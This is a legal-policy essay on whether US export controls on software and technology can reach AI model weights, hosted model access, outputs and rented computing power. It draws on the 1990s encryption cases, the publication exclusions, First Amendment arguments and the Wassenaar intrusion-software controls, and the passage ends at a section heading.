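# Whether export controls on software and technology can reach AI model weights and model access

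## What export control law controls, and the four things an AI company can supply

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can pass to foreign countries or foreign people. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from military rivals. In the United States, several departments share the work. The State Department licenses arms exports, the Treasury runs financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

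These rules fit an AI company less easily than a maker of machine tools. An AI company's main asset is a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The company usually sells hosted access, in which the model stays on its servers and customers send prompts and receive outputs through an app or a programming interface (API). On June 12, 2026, Commerce required a licence before any foreign person could use two models made by Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That made it a practical question whether dual-use law can reach the weights, and whether it can reach a foreigner who only sends prompts.

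Congress set out the purposes of export controls in the *Export Control Reform* chapter of the U.S. Code, which contains ECRA. Controls should restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, or should serve foreign policy and international obligations. One stated aim is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Congress also told the executive to consider the effect on the American economy before imposing controls, and to use them only to the extent necessary. Fergusson and Kerr (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, describe balancing security and competitiveness as a decades-old difficulty.

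### From item to licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, a guide to using the regulations, lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. For AI, it helps to divide the inquiry into smaller steps, because the hard cases depend on steps that a seller of machine tools would pass without noticing.

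**Is there an item?** The EAR control "items", and an item is a commodity, software or technology. The word "service" does not appear in that definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations, supplies the rest of the vocabulary:

- *Software* is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and a program is a "sequence of instructions to carry out a process".
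- *Source code* is a "convenient expression of one or more processes", in practice the text that programmers write.
- *Object code* is the "equipment executable form" that a programming system compiles from source code.
- *Technology* is "information necessary for" making or using an item, which includes developing, installing, maintaining and repairing it. It can take any form, from a blueprint to a conversation.

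Model weights are hard to classify under these terms. They are numbers that contain no instructions for a computer; a separate program reads them and does the arithmetic. That counts against calling them software. Technology is a better fit if the weights are information that someone needs in order to use the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order, takes this view and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who called the weights "the actual technology item itself". But technology in the EAR is always technology *for* some item, so anyone who classifies weights as technology has to name the item they serve. The glossary's examples of technology do include "models", but Mayer Brown points out that the word dates from 1996 or earlier and so cannot refer to AI models of the present kind.

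**Is the item subject to the EAR?** This test determines jurisdiction, and it is broad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled American content (25 per cent for most destinations, 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted ones) and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain foreign-made items produced with specified American technology or equipment. Published information and software are excluded, with some exceptions. So is any information that does not meet the definition of technology, an exclusion that matters for a chatbot's ordinary replies. Jurisdiction alone does not create a duty to get a licence, and most items subject to the EAR can leave the country without one.

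The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Part 738* explains how to read one. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics, 4 for computers and 5 for telecommunications and information security. The letter gives the kind of item: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. The last three digits indicate the type of control, with 000 to 099, for example, marking national security. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, an entry for electronic equipment. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on certain closed weights (weights that the developer keeps) under 4E091, which classed them as technology in the computer category. According to Mayer Brown, the Trump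 administration later adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule. An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but has no entry on the list belongs to a residual class called EAR99.

Whether an item needs a licence depends on its destination as well as its ECCN. The exporter takes the reasons for control listed in the ECCN entry and checks on a Country Chart whether they apply to the destination. In a worked example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The imaginary entry carries national-security and anti-terrorism controls, and the chart has an X for Chad under national security only. One X is enough to require a licence, unless a licence exception (a standing permission with conditions) applies. The exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000 in this entry, so the exporter must check whether another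 exception applies.

Part 734 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations defines an *export* first as an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", by any means, so emailing a file abroad counts. A *reexport* is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* is a change of user or use within the same foreign country.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, a company can also make an export without sending anything abroad. It makes a *deemed export* if it releases or transfers source code or technology (the rule leaves out object code) to a foreign person who is inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but green-card holders and refugees with protected status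 do not. *Release* means an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of either. Whether a user who only queries a model has received a release is contested.

How weights are classified matters because the deemed export rule excludes object code. If weights are technology, letting a foreign engineer work on them in San Francisco may be a deemed export. If they are closer to object code, it is not, although sending the file to the engineer's home country would still be an export.

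Congress defines "export" more loosely than BIS does. In the U.S. Code, an export "includes" shipment abroad and release to a foreign person in the United States, whereas in the EAR it "means" those acts, plus a special rule on spacecraft. BIS also states in Part 734 that it is describing how far it has used its authority, not the full extent of that authority. BIS could therefore arguably adopt a wider definition by new regulation. Until it does, exporters can reasonably hold it to the current text.

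### Three ways to impose a licence

A company whose item is not on the list may still need a licence. In Part 732, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divides its ten "general prohibitions" into three that depend on the list and the Country Chart and seven that concern conduct, such as dealing with a banned party or exporting for a forbidden purpose. The seven cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, unless BIS specifies otherwise. One of them forbids US persons to support weapons-proliferation projects, and it can bind them even when the software or technology is public and outside the EAR.

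**List-based controls** are the ordinary method. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list describing items by their technical properties, and every exporter has to comply. For example, the most advanced computing items, listed under 3A090 and 4A090, need a licence when they are bound for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which includes China (Holland & Knight, 2026). The list determines which transactions need a licence, and BIS sets a separate policy on how readily it grants one. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents, for China and Macau, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, but left the licence requirement in place.

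Listing an item requires a technical description that covers the dangerous item and little else. When BIS wants to act before it has settled on a description, it can use a temporary series of entries, 0Y521. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this series for AI models once it has identified the parameters that concern it.

**End-use controls** restrict exports based on the customer and the purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) sets them out in Part 744, alongside the Entity List, a register of named foreign parties with whom trade needs a licence. A typical example is section 744.22, as reproduced by Pocket Law, which forbids exporting any item subject to the EAR without a licence if the exporter has "knowledge" that the item is meant, even in part, for military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries. The Bureau's definition of knowledge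 in Part 772 includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Even so, such a control depends on what the seller can find out. A firm shipping a few large machines can investigate each buyer, but a firm with millions of account holders knows little about most of them.

**Is-informed letters** let the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for specified transactions, whatever the exporter knows or believes about its customers. Many end-use rules provide for this. Under the 2024 text of section 744.22, for example, the agency may "inform" a person of the requirement by individual notice or by publication in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. A company may not complete even a shipment that is already in transit when the notice arrives (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

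BIS can give notice with few formalities. For example, the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) on certain cameras with possible military uses lets BIS give notice where it finds an "unacceptable risk of diversion". A Deputy Assistant Secretary must give or direct the notice, which may be oral if a signed written notice follows within two working days. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has fairly regularly sent notices of this kind by letter to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, about named counterparties in China. Commerce has not published the letters, and wider public rules have often followed.

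A letter is fast and secret, which makes it attractive to an agency that faces a sudden risk, but it leaves competitors unsure whether the same rule will apply to them. A letter also does not obviously expand what counts as an item subject to the EAR or as an export. Section 744.22 gives the agency power to require a licence for exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to the EAR. If a company's dealings with its users involve no item, or no export, it has a reasonable argument that the letter does not apply to those dealings.

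### Weights, access, outputs and computing power

The phrase "exporting AI" covers at least four technically different things an AI company can supply, and what the foreign party receives depends on which one it is.

*Weights* can be transferred as files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine) make up the entire working model, according to the Harvard Law Review. A recipient with enough chips can run it without the developer's permission, train it further or pass on copies, and the developer cannot take it back. Under Part 734 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations, handing over a decryption key, network access code or password needs the same authorisation as handing over the technology or software it unlocks, if the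 sender knows that an unauthorised release will result.

With *hosted access*, the model files stay on the provider's server. The user sends a prompt to that server, which turns it into numbers, runs them through the weights, produces a reply piece by piece and sends it back over the internet. The user doesn't see the weights, the architecture or any source code, and can use the model only for as long as the provider allows. Because the provider can keep a log, refuse a request or close the account, a control on access can take effect after the first day of use in a way that a control on weights cannot.

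*Outputs* are the particular texts, programs or images that a model returns. They differ from access because an output may be controllable for what it contains, whatever produced it. Rozenshtein, whose argument the Harvard Law Review reports, has raised the possibility that a reply is itself "technology" when it contains information necessary for developing something the EAR regulate. On that theory, it wouldn't matter whether the model was released, since the user plainly received the reply. Most replies would still not be controlled, because the list entries for technology generally cover only what is "required", meaning the part "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the controlled performance. In the example that the Bureau of Industry and Security gives in Part 772, a product becomes controlled at 400 MHz. Techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E brings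 the product to 400, so only D and E are required technology. By the same reasoning, an entry might cover a chatbot's description of one decisive step in chip-making but would not cover its general account of the process. A provider would have to classify each reply separately, and could not do so before the model generated it.

Outputs can also transfer some of a model's ability without its weights. In distillation, a developer asks one model a very large number of questions and trains another on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, have done this to its models. Distillation is the most likely basis for arguing that access amounts to a transfer of the model. But the essay also notes that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, and BIS still excludes object code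 from the deemed-export rule.

A cloud company that supplies *computing power* rents out time on chips in its data centre, without supplying a model of its own. The customer sends in code and data and gets back results. The chips are listed commodities, but they stay in the data centre. The results may include the weights of a new model that the customer has trained. Every item in the United States is subject to the EAR, so if weights are an item, a foreign firm that trains a model on rented chips in Virginia and downloads it is, on the plain text, exporting an item from the United States. Without a list entry for weights, that export would ordinarily need no licence unless an end-use or similar control applied.

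The table sets four transactions beside the legal question that each raises.

| Transaction | What passes | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer downloads a model's weights | A complete copy of the weights leaves the United States | Are the weights an item subject to the EAR, and does a list entry or an end-use control require a licence? |
| A foreign employee in California handles the weights | Nothing leaves the country, but the employee can read or copy the files | Are weights "technology" or source code, so that the employee's access is a deemed export? |
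| A user in Paris sends a prompt | The prompt comes in and a reply goes out; the weights stay on the server | Has the provider exported or released the model, or exported technology in the reply? |
| A foreign firm rents chips in an American data centre | Code and data come in and results go out; the chips stay in place | Is remote use of a chip an export of the chip, and if not, can another control reach it? |

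In practice, companies combine these. An American company may serve a user in Paris from a data centre in Ireland. The user receives only text, but the company has first sent a copy of the weights to Ireland. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts unclassified software and technology sent with strong end-to-end encryption, provided nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. This plainly helps a company that keeps backups abroad. It is less clear how far it helps a company that decrypts the weights in Ireland to run the model, with local staff in the building.

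## Encryption source code, publication and open-weight models

Encryption software raised many of the same questions in the 1990s. An encryption program scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use such programs to hide their messages from US intelligence agencies. But academics designed many of the programs and wanted to publish their work. Phil Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued, and the courts considered whether the government could require a licence before someone sent code abroad or put it on the internet. Lawyers who argue about publishing model weights still start from these cases.

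### Licensing encryption in the 1990s

Until December 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed an arms licence for it. President Clinton then moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote special rules for it into the EAR. These rules were stricter than those for other software, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, unless the poster took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. The usual exclusions for public software and fundamental research did not apply. Officials decided each application by asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President,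 who had no deadline, and an applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court.

Printed code did not need a licence, even when the same code on a disk did. Karn asked the State Department in February 1994 to rule on *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contains printed source code, according to the department's *Defendants' Statement of Material Facts*. The department answered that the book was in the public domain and outside its jurisdiction, according to *Legal Cases*, an archive kept by the digital-rights group EFF. Karn then asked about a diskette containing source code for several of the book's algorithms. In June 1995 the State Department (1995) confirmed, on his appeal, that the diskette was a defence article on the US Munitions List, which meant he could not export it, according to Venable (1996), the law firm that represented him.

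The State Department's *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* defended the distinction by citing Karn's concession that the source code on the diskette was only a few steps from a working encryption program. That was true, but a foreigner could also type in the code from the book.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected Karn's statutory and constitutional claims. He opened the opinion by complaining that people "needlessly invoked" the courts in such disputes. While Karn's appeal was pending, control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without settling the constitutional question. Venable (1998) was still arguing that the licensing rule violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

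Bernstein's lawsuit got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper, two short computer programs and, later, instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them, and dropped that requirement for the paper only after he sued. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled against the State Department's rules and then, in August 1997, against the Commerce Department's, which she found had singled out encryption software. Her injunction also protected anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, but she suspended it while the government appealed.

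In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The majority first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the rules as a whole, which he could do if they gave officials wide discretion and bore closely enough on expression. The judges readily found wide discretion, because a standard of "national security and foreign policy interests" barely limits an official. On expression, they relied on sworn statements from cryptographers and programmers that people in the field use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code also controls a computer. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that "one drop" of functionality could not remove constitutional protection from text that people write for others to read.

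A licensing scheme for speech can survive if it has the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove that the ban is justified. The encryption rules had no firm time limit and no judicial review, so the majority struck them down without deciding whether the burden-of-proof requirement applied.

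The majority called its holding narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. The government had not argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security. Courts may, very rarely, allow a prior restraint (a ban imposed before publication) on that ground. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, since most people who want the code want to use it. He would have let Bernstein challenge how the rules applied to him, but not the rules themselves.

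The panel's opinion is not binding today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, which never ruled on the merits. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* cites the withdrawal order.

Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption code in his course material. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained listed software. The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code was "inherently functional" and that people who exported it were nearly always supplying a working tool, not an idea.

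In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. But in a passage that Linux Today's *Law News Network* quotes, Chief Judge Boyce Martin added that national security interests can outweigh protected speech. He found that the record did not settle the matter. The court sent the case back because Commerce had amended its rules and the trial judge had to decide whether Junger could challenge the new ones as a whole. The ruling is therefore good authority that source code is speech, but it does not establish that the government may never require a license for it.

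Commerce had made the amendments in January 2000. The amendments let people post public encryption source code online without prior review if they sent BIS the web address, or a copy, by the time of export. They still barred people from knowingly sending the code to a handful of embargoed countries. At first the code remained subject to the EAR and people exported it under a licence exception, so Commerce kept jurisdiction over it. Later amendments removed it from the EAR.

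Under BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, a person who publishes encryption source code now has to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that are neither published nor approved by a recognised standards body. The notice is an email giving the web address or attaching the code. A publisher must send another if the address changes, but not for each update at the same address. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* advises open-source developers to check that their code is public, and then that it either uses a standard method or is covered by a notice they have sent. Under the regulation, the government still controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveys. This was the theory behind the old controls, and the government could use the same reasoning for weights.

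### When weights count as published

Most other software and technology is no longer subject to the EAR once it is published. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), unclassified technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes release through open libraries, open conferences, public websites and subscriptions that anyone can buy. Researchers may also send a manuscript, an algorithm or a dataset to foreign co-authors or reviewers before publication if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it.

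An American company that posts a model's weights on a website open to the public is doing something the regulation lists as an example of publication. Requiring users to create an account or pay would not obviously defeat the exclusion, as long as anyone can do so. A developer that approves each applicant separately would have a much weaker case. The exclusion applies to technology and software, and weights fit neither definition comfortably. If they are neither, they are probably not an item at all, so the problem matters less here than it does for closed weights. "Unclassified" refers to government secrecy, so a company's trade secrets can still be unclassified.

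The licence attached to the download can also affect whether the weights count as published. Many developers let people copy a model but forbid certain uses, such as weapons work. Those weights should still count as published, because a limit on use does not stop anyone from passing on a copy. On the plain text of the EAR, a licence that forbids redistribution takes the weights outside the exclusion for published material. The result is less clear when a developer allows redistribution only to people who accept the same terms. Legal scholars doubt that developers could enforce many of these terms, partly because copyright may not cover weights, but a restriction that would fail in court might still count as a restriction under the EAR.

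Model weights are unpublished until the first upload finishes, which raises the question of whether the upload itself is an export of unpublished technology. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, older guidance in question-and-answer form, deals with a scientist who sends a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. She needs no licence, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The same reasoning protects the first upload of a model, although the example concerns a scientific paper and not a file that runs on a computer.

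Weights that pass these tests are not subject to the EAR, so list entries, ordinary end-use controls and is-informed letters cannot reach them. The rule described earlier against Americans supporting weapons-proliferation projects can still apply. BIS has accepted that weights can be published. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the agency's January 2025 entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, left out weights that met the section 734.7 test. The exclusion covers only what the developer has made public. If a company downloads open weights, trains them further and keeps the result private, the exclusion does not cover the new weights.

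BIS could also narrow the exclusion, as it has done for files used to make guns. Under eCFR section 734.7(c), software or technology for producing certain firearms stays subject to the EAR after someone posts it online, if the file is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. BIS could write a similar paragraph for weights, which are also ready to load into a computer. It would have to describe the dangerous models, which is harder than describing a file for a gun part because one model may write poetry, debug software and explain virology. Such a rule could stop an American developer from posting its next model without a licence, but it could not retrieve copies of earlier models that people had already downloaded.

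### Whether a hosted model can be "published"

The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have argued that its model fell outside the EAR, because section 734.7 excludes widely disseminated software. On that argument, a model that millions of people use through an app is already public, even though nobody can download it. The best textual support is the section's reference to subscriptions, since anyone who pays for a chatbot has, in an ordinary sense, subscribed to something open to all.

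The regulation's text still does not support treating public access to a chatbot as publication of its weights. The regulation requires the technology or software itself to be available. Unlike newspaper subscribers, who receive the newspaper itself, chatbot subscribers receive only replies. They have no copy of the weights to pass on, so the weights are not available "without restrictions upon their further dissemination" in any useful sense. If public use amounted to publication, a company could remove its secret weights from the EAR by selling access to the model, then send the weights file to anyone abroad without a licence, which BIS is unlikely to have intended.

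The argument works better as a reply to the government than as a claim about the weights. To treat a prompt as an export of the model, Commerce has to maintain that using a model reveals its technology to the user. But if use reveals the technology, a developer that lets everyone use the model has revealed it to everyone, which looks much like publication. Commerce could answer that the developer's terms of service still restrict what users may pass on, or that a user who can extract technology through thousands of queries has not received what an ordinary subscriber receives. Neither answer is absurd, but both make it harder to treat every prompt as a release. A developer that offers a model only to customers it has vetted could not use this reply.

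### Are weights speech?

If BIS narrowed the exclusion, American developers would need the government's permission to publish. Arguing that the rule only concerned exports would not help the government. The Ninth Circuit judges focused on Bernstein's own right to speak, regardless of foreign readers' rights, and pointed out that a control on internet posting restricts what Americans can say to each other.

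Opponents of licensing start from the encryption cases, arguing that if source code is speech, weights should be too. One public comment warned that restrictions would "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", a claim that a writer in Lawfare quotes and rejects. A different Lawfare essay goes further, arguing that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech" because they are models of human expression, and that a court should allow the government to restrict them only for the most compelling reasons. Its author concedes that the point is contestable.

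Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, instead argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's aims and design its guardrails. He draws the editorial argument from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court discussed online platforms' choices about content. Both arguments help a company that offers hosted access more directly than a publisher of weights, since a court could protect a model's outputs without holding that the weights are speech.

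The Lawfare article rejecting the comment argues that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers, whereas weights function only as machine-readable instructions. The withdrawn Bernstein opinion supports this objection more than it supports the developers. Judge Fletcher relied on the fact that people read source code, and Bernstein's entire program took up fewer than four printed pages. She did not rule on object code, and a model's trillion unlabelled numbers are even harder for people to read than object code.

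Developers could offer expert testimony, as Bernstein did. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and build on them, and many would no doubt testify to that. But the government offered no evidence against Bernstein's experts, which made his case easier than a case about weights is likely to be. Testimony that scientists need weights would also show only that weights are useful for science, as a microscope is, and not that anyone uses them to communicate with other people.

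A third group of writers, in Lawfare, takes a middle position that seems the most persuasive. They regard AI systems as tools for composing and refining expression, or for non-expressive purposes such as designing proteins. The First Amendment gives such tools some protection, though less than it gives speech. A law forbidding models to criticise the government would still fail, but a narrow rule on models with a dangerous capability would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. Even so, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, warns that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

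In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. Bernstein shows a good practical reason to do so. The government asked the judges to strike down only the rules for source code, but they refused to rewrite the regulations line by line, and the ruling also covered encryption hardware and object code. If a licensing regime lacked safeguards, a court could similarly strike down the whole regime in a case brought by one sympathetic plaintiff.

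Present export law meets the Freedman safeguards poorly. BIS still reviews encryption licences under the same broad national-security and foreign-policy standard that the Ninth Circuit panel found to be hardly a limit. Congress has exempted Commerce's work under ECRA from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge agency decisions in court. An is-informed letter can take effect without a hearing. A scheme for weights that followed Freedman would include published technical criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge, and the government would have to prove its case. Officials might object that they cannot test a new model properly in a few weeks, or that they cannot argue about its most dangerous abilities in open court. Courts have ways of handling secret evidence, but the objection about time is harder to answer.

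The government could also argue that a particular model is dangerous enough to justify banning its publication. The test, from the 1971 Pentagon Papers litigation, is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Evidence that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon might meet that test, but general evidence that AI helps America's rivals would not.

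### The Berman Amendment

Sanctions law has a limit on controlling information that ECRA lacks. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a President who has declared a national emergency can block many kinds of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury bases most of its sanctions programmes on that authority. Congress passed the Berman Amendment in 1988 to exempt books, films and other "informational materials" from these powers. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, section 734.7 of the EAR serves a similar purpose. BIS can change that section, which it wrote, but only Congress can change the Berman Amendment.

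The amendment limits only the powers that IEEPA grants. After the old export statute lapsed in 1994, Presidents used IEEPA to keep the EAR, the dual-use export controls, in force for most of the years until 2018. That is why the amendment came up in the second round of Karn's litigation. Congress then enacted ECRA as a permanent statutory basis for the EAR, without the same limit. Anyone who wants to stop Commerce from requiring licenses for weights under ECRA therefore has to rely on the wording of the regulations or on the Constitution.

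No court has settled whether weights are informational materials. The Treasury's exemption covers materials that already exist, so it fits a finished weights file better than a chatbot reply that has not yet been generated. The Harvard Law Review essay describes both the hosted model and its outputs as arguably informational, and a company called Legion LegalTech has made that argument in its suit over the June 2026 order. The government would presumably respond, as it did about Karn's diskette, that something that runs on a computer is a tool.

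### Chinese open-weight models and the remaining controls

American policy on open weights has been unsettled. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions, according to a September 2026 essay in Lawfare.

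By then the Chinese models were close to the American frontier and widely used. The same Lawfare essay puts Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 27, 2026, within one generation of the best American models. Writers in Lawfare reported in July that the share of Chinese open-weight models in traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had risen from under 2 per cent to about 61 per cent. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so the figure overstates the Chinese share of all AI use. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out the day after Commerce's June order against Anthropic, and foreign customers who lost access to an American model that week could download a Chinese one instead.

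US export controls can do little about those weights directly. A model trained in China is not of US origin. BIS might try to claim jurisdiction over it under the foreign direct product rule if its developer used controlled American chips, but section 734.7 excludes published technology and software wherever they come from. An American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it, and export law mainly restricts exports. Sanctions on Moonshot could cut it off from American banks and customers, but a ban on downloading its free weights would conflict with the Berman Amendment.

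Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to train a frontier model, and an August 2026 essay in Just Security argues that they will build on whichever open models they can get. If export controls stopped American developers from publishing open weights, those users would turn to Chinese models, and Chinese progress would probably not slow. This is a strong objection to a broad ban, but a weaker one to a licence requirement for a model that is well ahead of any open model and has a specific dangerous ability, because users would have no equivalent to turn to, at least for some months.

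In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Khawam spent more than a decade as a State Department lawyer, partly on export controls, according to Just Security's *Joe Khawam*. The existing rules leave a few places where a control could apply. BIS can list an American developer's weights before release, while they are still closed, as it could list other technology. After release, anyone who wants to run a very large model still needs many advanced chips, which are listed goods. BIS can also put a foreign laboratory on the Entity List, which makes it harder for the laboratory to buy the American equipment it needs for its next model. Chip controls become less effective as developers make capable models smaller,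 though, and they cannot stop people from running a model that works on an ordinary laptop.

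## Controls on intrusion software and models that write exploits

In 2013 governments again tried to control a kind of security software, this time programs that break into computers. The control-list entries they agreed on are the only ones written for hacking tools, so they are the obvious place to look for a rule on AI models that can find a software flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Fear of such models motivated Commerce's June 2026 order against Anthropic.

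### The Wassenaar entries and the 2015 proposal

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. The lists date from 1996. Members amend them by consensus each December, and each government then writes the changes into its own law, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) explains. An American exporter therefore has to follow the EAR, not the Wassenaar list itself.

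The 2013 entries depend on the term "intrusion software". Under the definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security still used in August 2026, a program must meet two conditions. Its makers must have specially designed or modified it to escape monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the device carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking a company's own equipment.

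Wassenaar's members listed the equipment and software that people use to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. One practical advantage is that an analyst can send a sample of malicious code to a colleague abroad without a licence.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to adopt the entries in a strict form. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and almost no licence exceptions would have applied. BIS promised to look favourably on sales to most American subsidiaries, to commercial partners in allied countries and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would have refused by default to license any product that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities (exploits for flaws the software's maker does not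 yet know about). Applicants would have had to hand over the relevant source code on request. BIS admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect business, and asked for comments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments on its proposed controls on intrusion software. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts the objections into three groups: many commenters thought the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, many expected a heavy licensing burden on ordinary security work, and many feared that the control on technology could cripple research into software flaws.

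That last fear was reasonable, because BIS had said that the technology entry would include proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. An American who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to explain privately to the company how an attacker could use it. She could have published the same explanation without a licence, even though attackers could then read it, because published technology is outside the EAR. The proposal also covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weak points.

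The United States took the issue back to the Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its draft, and in December 2017 the members published three changes. They narrowed the entries for equipment and software by using the phrase "command and control", which BIS thought described malicious tools more precisely. They also exempted tools that only deliver basic software updates with the owner's permission, and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

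These two exemptions depend on who receives the information. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information with the people responsible for dealing with an incident. Neither covers two researchers who compare notes out of general interest. When commenters complained about this, BIS replied in its final rule (Federal Register, 2022) that most of what they wanted to share was never controlled. Its examples included the tactics of malicious actors and the names of products with flaws.

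### The American entries and License Exception ACE

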